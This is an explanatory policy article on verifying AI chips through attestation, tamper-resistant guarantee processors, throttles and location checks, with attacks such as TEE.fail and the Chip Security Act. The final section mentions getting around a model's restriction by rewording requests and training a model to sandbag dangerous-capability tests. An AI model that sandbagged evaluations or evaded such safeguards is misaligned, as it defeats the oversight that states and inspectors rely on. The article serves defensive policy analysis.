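These proposals depend on attestation, a cryptographic proof from a chip of what software or model it is running. Attestation uses the same kind of key pair as signed firmware, but here the chip holds the private key and does the signing:

1. Each chip has its own private key, and the maker vouches for the matching public key.
2. The chip calculates a fingerprint of the software it has loaded. This is a short number that changes completely if even one bit of the software changes.
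3. The person checking sends the chip a random number.
4. The chip signs the fingerprint and the random number together and sends them back.
5. The checker verifies the signature and compares the fingerprint with a list of approved versions.

The random number stops the holder from reusing an old answer. Nobody can work backwards from the fingerprint to the software, so the checker can confirm that a chip has loaded a particular model without seeing the model's weights.

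### The flexHEG design

The main design for using attestation between states is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues described it for ARIA, a British government research funding agency, in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025).

One proposed design adds a second, smaller computer, called the guarantee processor, between the AI chip and the outside world. It can read everything that goes in or out of the chip, encrypt and sign data, and block some kinds of work according to rules in its firmware. A sealed enclosure surrounds both processors and the chip's memory. If someone tampers with the enclosure, a separate circuit wipes the secrets inside, including the signing key. Like a modern American warhead, the device could also disable itself. It would do this by blowing many microscopic fuses in the AI chip.

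Depending on the agreement, either the chip's owner alone or a group of states could change the rules. The guarantee processor could also require a firmware update at set intervals, such as every three months, and block the chip until it received one.

Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version of this is feasible, but expect early versions to be less secure and support simpler rules.

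### One promise, step by step

Suppose country A has a model that refuses to help attack power grids, and wants to assure country B that a certain civilian data centre runs only that model. Petrie and colleagues leave the terms of such an agreement open, but A and B could combine the parts of their design like this:

1. Engineers from both countries study the published design, monitor the factory and take apart a random sample of finished devices. Each device generates its private key inside the enclosure, and both countries keep a list of the public keys.
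2. A trains the model on these devices. The guarantee processors encrypt the weights before letting them leave, so that only devices on the list can decrypt them.
3. B writes tests of the restriction and keeps them secret from A. The devices run the tests on the model and send B a signed score and the model's fingerprint.
4. Both countries sign a rule for the data centre. Its devices may load only the model with that fingerprint, together with an agreed filter. Changing the rule takes both signatures.
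5. When an operator starts a job, the guarantee processor decrypts the weights, calculates their fingerprint and refuses the job if the model or the filter is wrong.
6. At unpredictable times, B sends the devices random numbers. Each device signs its number along with the rule in force and the fingerprints of its firmware and model.
7. If A opens a device, the device wipes its key and can no longer answer. B can't distinguish a wiped device from a broken one, so the agreement has to say how many may fall silent before inspectors visit.

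A can still leave the arrangement by unplugging the devices, but B would find out at the next check. Russia had a similar warning about the converted American submarine tubes while New START inspections lasted.

The promise means much less if A trained the model on ordinary chips, because A would then have an unencrypted copy that it could run anywhere without the filter.

A could use the same parts to let B run the model on B's own territory. B would get private access that A couldn't revoke, and A would know that B couldn't copy the weights or remove the safeguards. Petrie and colleagues suggest this as a way for a country that leads in AI to reassure its rivals. B would then hold the devices and have a reason to break into them.

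### Licences, cluster limits and throttles

Other proposals require less of the chip. O'Gara and colleagues, who drew on an August 2024 workshop, describe chips that work only with a valid licence. A signed licence could allow a fixed amount of computing, and a counter that only goes up would keep the owner from using the same licence twice. They also describe encrypted links between chips, which could limit how many chips work together. Developers typically train leading models on more than 100,000 connected Nvidia H100 chips, so a cap would hinder that training, but it wouldn't stop someone from removing a model's refusals, which takes only a few chips.

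In July 2026, Ma, Forzani and two Princeton colleagues proposed a throttle that can slow some kinds of work more than others. Its four controls limit the chip's L2 cache (fast on-chip memory that the cores share) and each core's access to its own memory. In a simulation of Nvidia's A100 chip, shrinking the cache to an eighth of its size cut performance by 80 per cent while a model was processing its input, but hardly affected performance while it was generating its answer. Making the cache eight times slower to respond mainly slowed the answer stage instead. The chip settled at its new speed within 80,000 clock cycles, or less than a tenth of a millisecond.

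Cutting a chip's speed by 80 per cent makes an hour's work take five hours. That gives people time to investigate a misbehaving model, but the throttle does not check whether the model has a particular restriction. The Princeton team leaves the decision to use the throttle to future methods of detecting bad behaviour on the chip, or to a signed command from a trusted authority. A developer worried about its own model could keep control of that command, but two rival states would have to agree on who sends it, and a state is unlikely to let a rival slow its chips.

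The team assumes that an attacker who has the chip cannot alter its circuits, so the proposal doesn't address whether a state's laboratory could.

### What exists in late 2026

Several of these parts are already available. Intel offers a service that checks a server's main processor together with one or more Nvidia chips. Nvidia's free monitoring service for data centres, Fleet Intelligence, has been generally available since May 2026 and uses attestation to confirm that chips are genuine and correctly configured.

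The more ambitious parts are much less advanced. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) graded the readiness of dozens of measures. Location tracking by secure hardware, limits on use built into chips, and models that run only on specific hardware all received the lowest grade, for measures that lack "even functional prototypes".

The grade for location tracking already looks out of date. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for chip tracking, says working prototypes exist on the H100. Alphabet, Google's parent company, tracks the location of its own AI chips across its data centres, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown*.

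| Part | Stage |
|---|---|
| Signed firmware, and attestation of a chip's software | Products |
| Software that reports which country a chip is in | Product |
| Location checks that time a chip's signed reply | Prototypes, according to a campaign group |
| Weights that only approved chips can decrypt | Encryption and attestation are on sale; no known version that withstands a state |
| Throttling by workload | Simulation |
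| Guarantee processor that enforces an agreement between states | Design |
| Enclosure that protects an AI chip from a state | Design; simpler enclosures protect bank keys |

### Checking where chips are

Location checks are the part closest to becoming law. The United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China, but smugglers have evaded the restrictions. Gomes cites a network that used falsified shipping papers to smuggle at least $160 million worth of Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips in about eight months. The Justice Department had broken it up by December 2025.

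A server can check roughly where a chip is by sending it a random number and timing the signed reply. Nothing travels faster than light, which covers 300 km in a millisecond, so a chip that replies to a server in Singapore within 4 milliseconds can't be more than 600 km away. A chip in southern China, nearly 2,000 km from Singapore, would need at least 13 milliseconds. An owner can delay the reply to make the chip seem further away, but can't make it seem nearer without extracting the signing key and putting it in another device.

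Reuters reported in 2025 that Representative Bill Foster, a physicist by training, planned to require chip tracking and to stop unlicensed chips from starting up. The Chip Security Act, which he and seven other House members introduced that May, would require only location checks. Under the current proposal the government could find a diverted chip but couldn't disable it, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026). Foster says he will introduce a stricter bill in 2027 that would require each advanced chip to verify its licence.

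The bill also leaves the method open. The version that a House committee passed in March 2026, quoted in Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), gives the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to require a security mechanism on exported chips. Timed replies would qualify, but so would "periodic" audits. Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, objects that an owner who knows when auditors are coming can move chips in or out beforehand. Random visits would solve this, and the text does not appear to rule them out.

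The industry's trade association called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Foster says Nvidia's representatives told him privately, "yeah, of course we can do this" (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026). They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment.

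Nvidia's own product has since weakened the industry's argument. The location software in Fleet Intelligence was at first optional, reported only the country and had no kill switch, according to Wccftech. On 30 November 2026 Nvidia said it would require the service for non-American "neoclouds", companies that rent out AI chips, according to *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026). It covers more than 100,000 chips, but Nvidia has not disclosed any penalties for refusing it, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*.

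Fleet Intelligence relies on a program that the customer installs on its own servers, so it mainly helps honest customers prove that they still have their chips. A smuggler would not install it, but the program can still expose diversion, because a company that bought 1,000 chips and can show only 900 has to explain the other 100.

Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that on 3 December Senator Tim Scott gave the last approval needed to add the Chip Security Act to the annual defence bill. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century, so the act will probably become law, but it had not by 4 December.

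### Attackers with years and laboratories

Fleet Intelligence relies on the customer's cooperation, but an agreement between rival states must allow for cheating by the holder. O'Gara and colleagues say that chip mechanisms may need to withstand attackers as capable as states, which they consider an unsolved problem. An AI chip is harder to seal than a test-ban sensor buried in concrete, because it needs power, cooling and fast connections to other chips.

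Today's commercial attestation does not meet this standard. In October 2025 a team including researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue University published TEE.fail, an attack that extracted attestation keys from current Intel server processors with equipment costing less than $1,000. The team showed that these keys could also undermine the protection on Nvidia's AI chips. The attack intercepted data moving to and from the server's memory, and Intel does not promise protection against that kind of physical access. The flexHEG design would block this route by putting the memory inside the enclosure.

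The cost of a successful attack depends on what the limit protects. Suppose that extracting the key from one device costs a state $200,000 in labour and ruined devices:

- To train a forbidden model on 100,000 devices, the state would have to free all of them, at a cost of $20 billion.
- To steal an encrypted model, it might need the key from only one device. Once it has decrypted the weights, it can run them on any suitable chip. Splitting the weights among eight devices would raise the cost to $1.6 million, which a state can easily afford.

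Hardware is therefore much better suited to limiting large amounts of computing than to keeping a model's weights secret.

With inspections, the enclosure would only have to last until the next visit. Barnett and colleagues see no technological obstacle to inspecting or continuously monitoring data centres. An inspector who counts sealed devices and checks them for damage also learns less about a country's AI than one who examines its models.

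### Chips already sold

Gomes supports putting these mechanisms in chips, but lists older hardware and large-scale attestation among the remaining problems. According to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026), Fleet Intelligence has attestation for Nvidia's two newest generations of chips, Blackwell and Vera Rubin, but not for the Hopper generation before them. Hopper includes the H100 and H200, the chips in the $160 million smuggling case.

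Older chips will matter less over time for training the largest models. Barnett and colleagues cite a forecast that the world's computing power for AI would grow tenfold in the two years after 2025, which would reduce 2025's chips to about a tenth of the total. But no chip now on sale has a guarantee processor, so the number of chips without one is still rising. An old chip can also keep running models long after it is too slow for leading training runs.

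### Trusting the country that makes the chip

Most advanced AI chips come from companies in the United States and allied countries, so other countries may suspect that the chips contain a hidden switch, as Pakistan did with American nuclear locks. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged backdoors in its H20 chip. Nvidia denied that the chip had any.

Petrie and colleagues propose publishing the whole flexHEG design and letting every party monitor the supply chain. They would also keep the tamper response separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody could trigger it remotely. These measures would help, but governments would still have to open samples to check that the factory had followed the published design. The AI chip in the enclosure would probably remain a trade secret, and someone could hide a switch there instead.

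Firmware updates more obviously give power to whoever signs them. If a chip stops working unless it is updated every three months, the signer can shut it down by withholding an update. Requiring several states to sign makes this worse, because any one of them could refuse. If one state's signature were enough, that state could loosen the rules alone. The states could agree that chips keep running under the old rules when they can't agree on an update, but then a known security flaw might go unrepaired.

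### One flaw in every unit

A design flaw in the guarantee processor could lead to a class break, in which one attack works on every device that uses it. An update can repair flawed firmware if the attacker hasn't already extracted the key, but a flaw in the circuits lasts for the life of the chip. Replacing 100,000 chips at tens of thousands of dollars each would cost billions. Publishing the design lets more people look for flaws before production, but it also helps attackers.

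A flaw in the controls could also disable chips that nobody meant to stop. O'Gara and colleagues warn that attacks on AI hardware could do serious harm once hospitals or power companies depend on it. Ma and Forzani call a complete shutdown switch "a single point of failure", which is one reason they prefer throttling. An attacker who took over a throttle could still slow every chip controlled by the same key.

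### What attestation cannot show

Even a perfect enclosure would prove only which model a chip had loaded and how it scored on which tests. The signature would still be valid if someone could get around the restriction by rewording a request. A could also train its model to do badly on tests of dangerous abilities and show those abilities later. Petrie and colleagues call preventing this a very difficult open problem. The devices could record how A trained the model, but A would find it hard to prove that the training was honest without revealing its methods.

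Location checks also do not show who is using a chip. A Chinese company can rent computing power in Malaysia without importing anything, which is why the United States introduced rules on remote access in November 2026. A state could also put a verified chip in a drone and swap it for another when war began.

B must also worry about chips missing from its list. If A has a million AI chips and B's estimate of the total is off by 1 per cent, A could have 10,000 chips that B knows nothing about. That is probably too few to train a leading model, but if each copy of a finished model needs eight chips, A could run 1,250 copies without the restriction.
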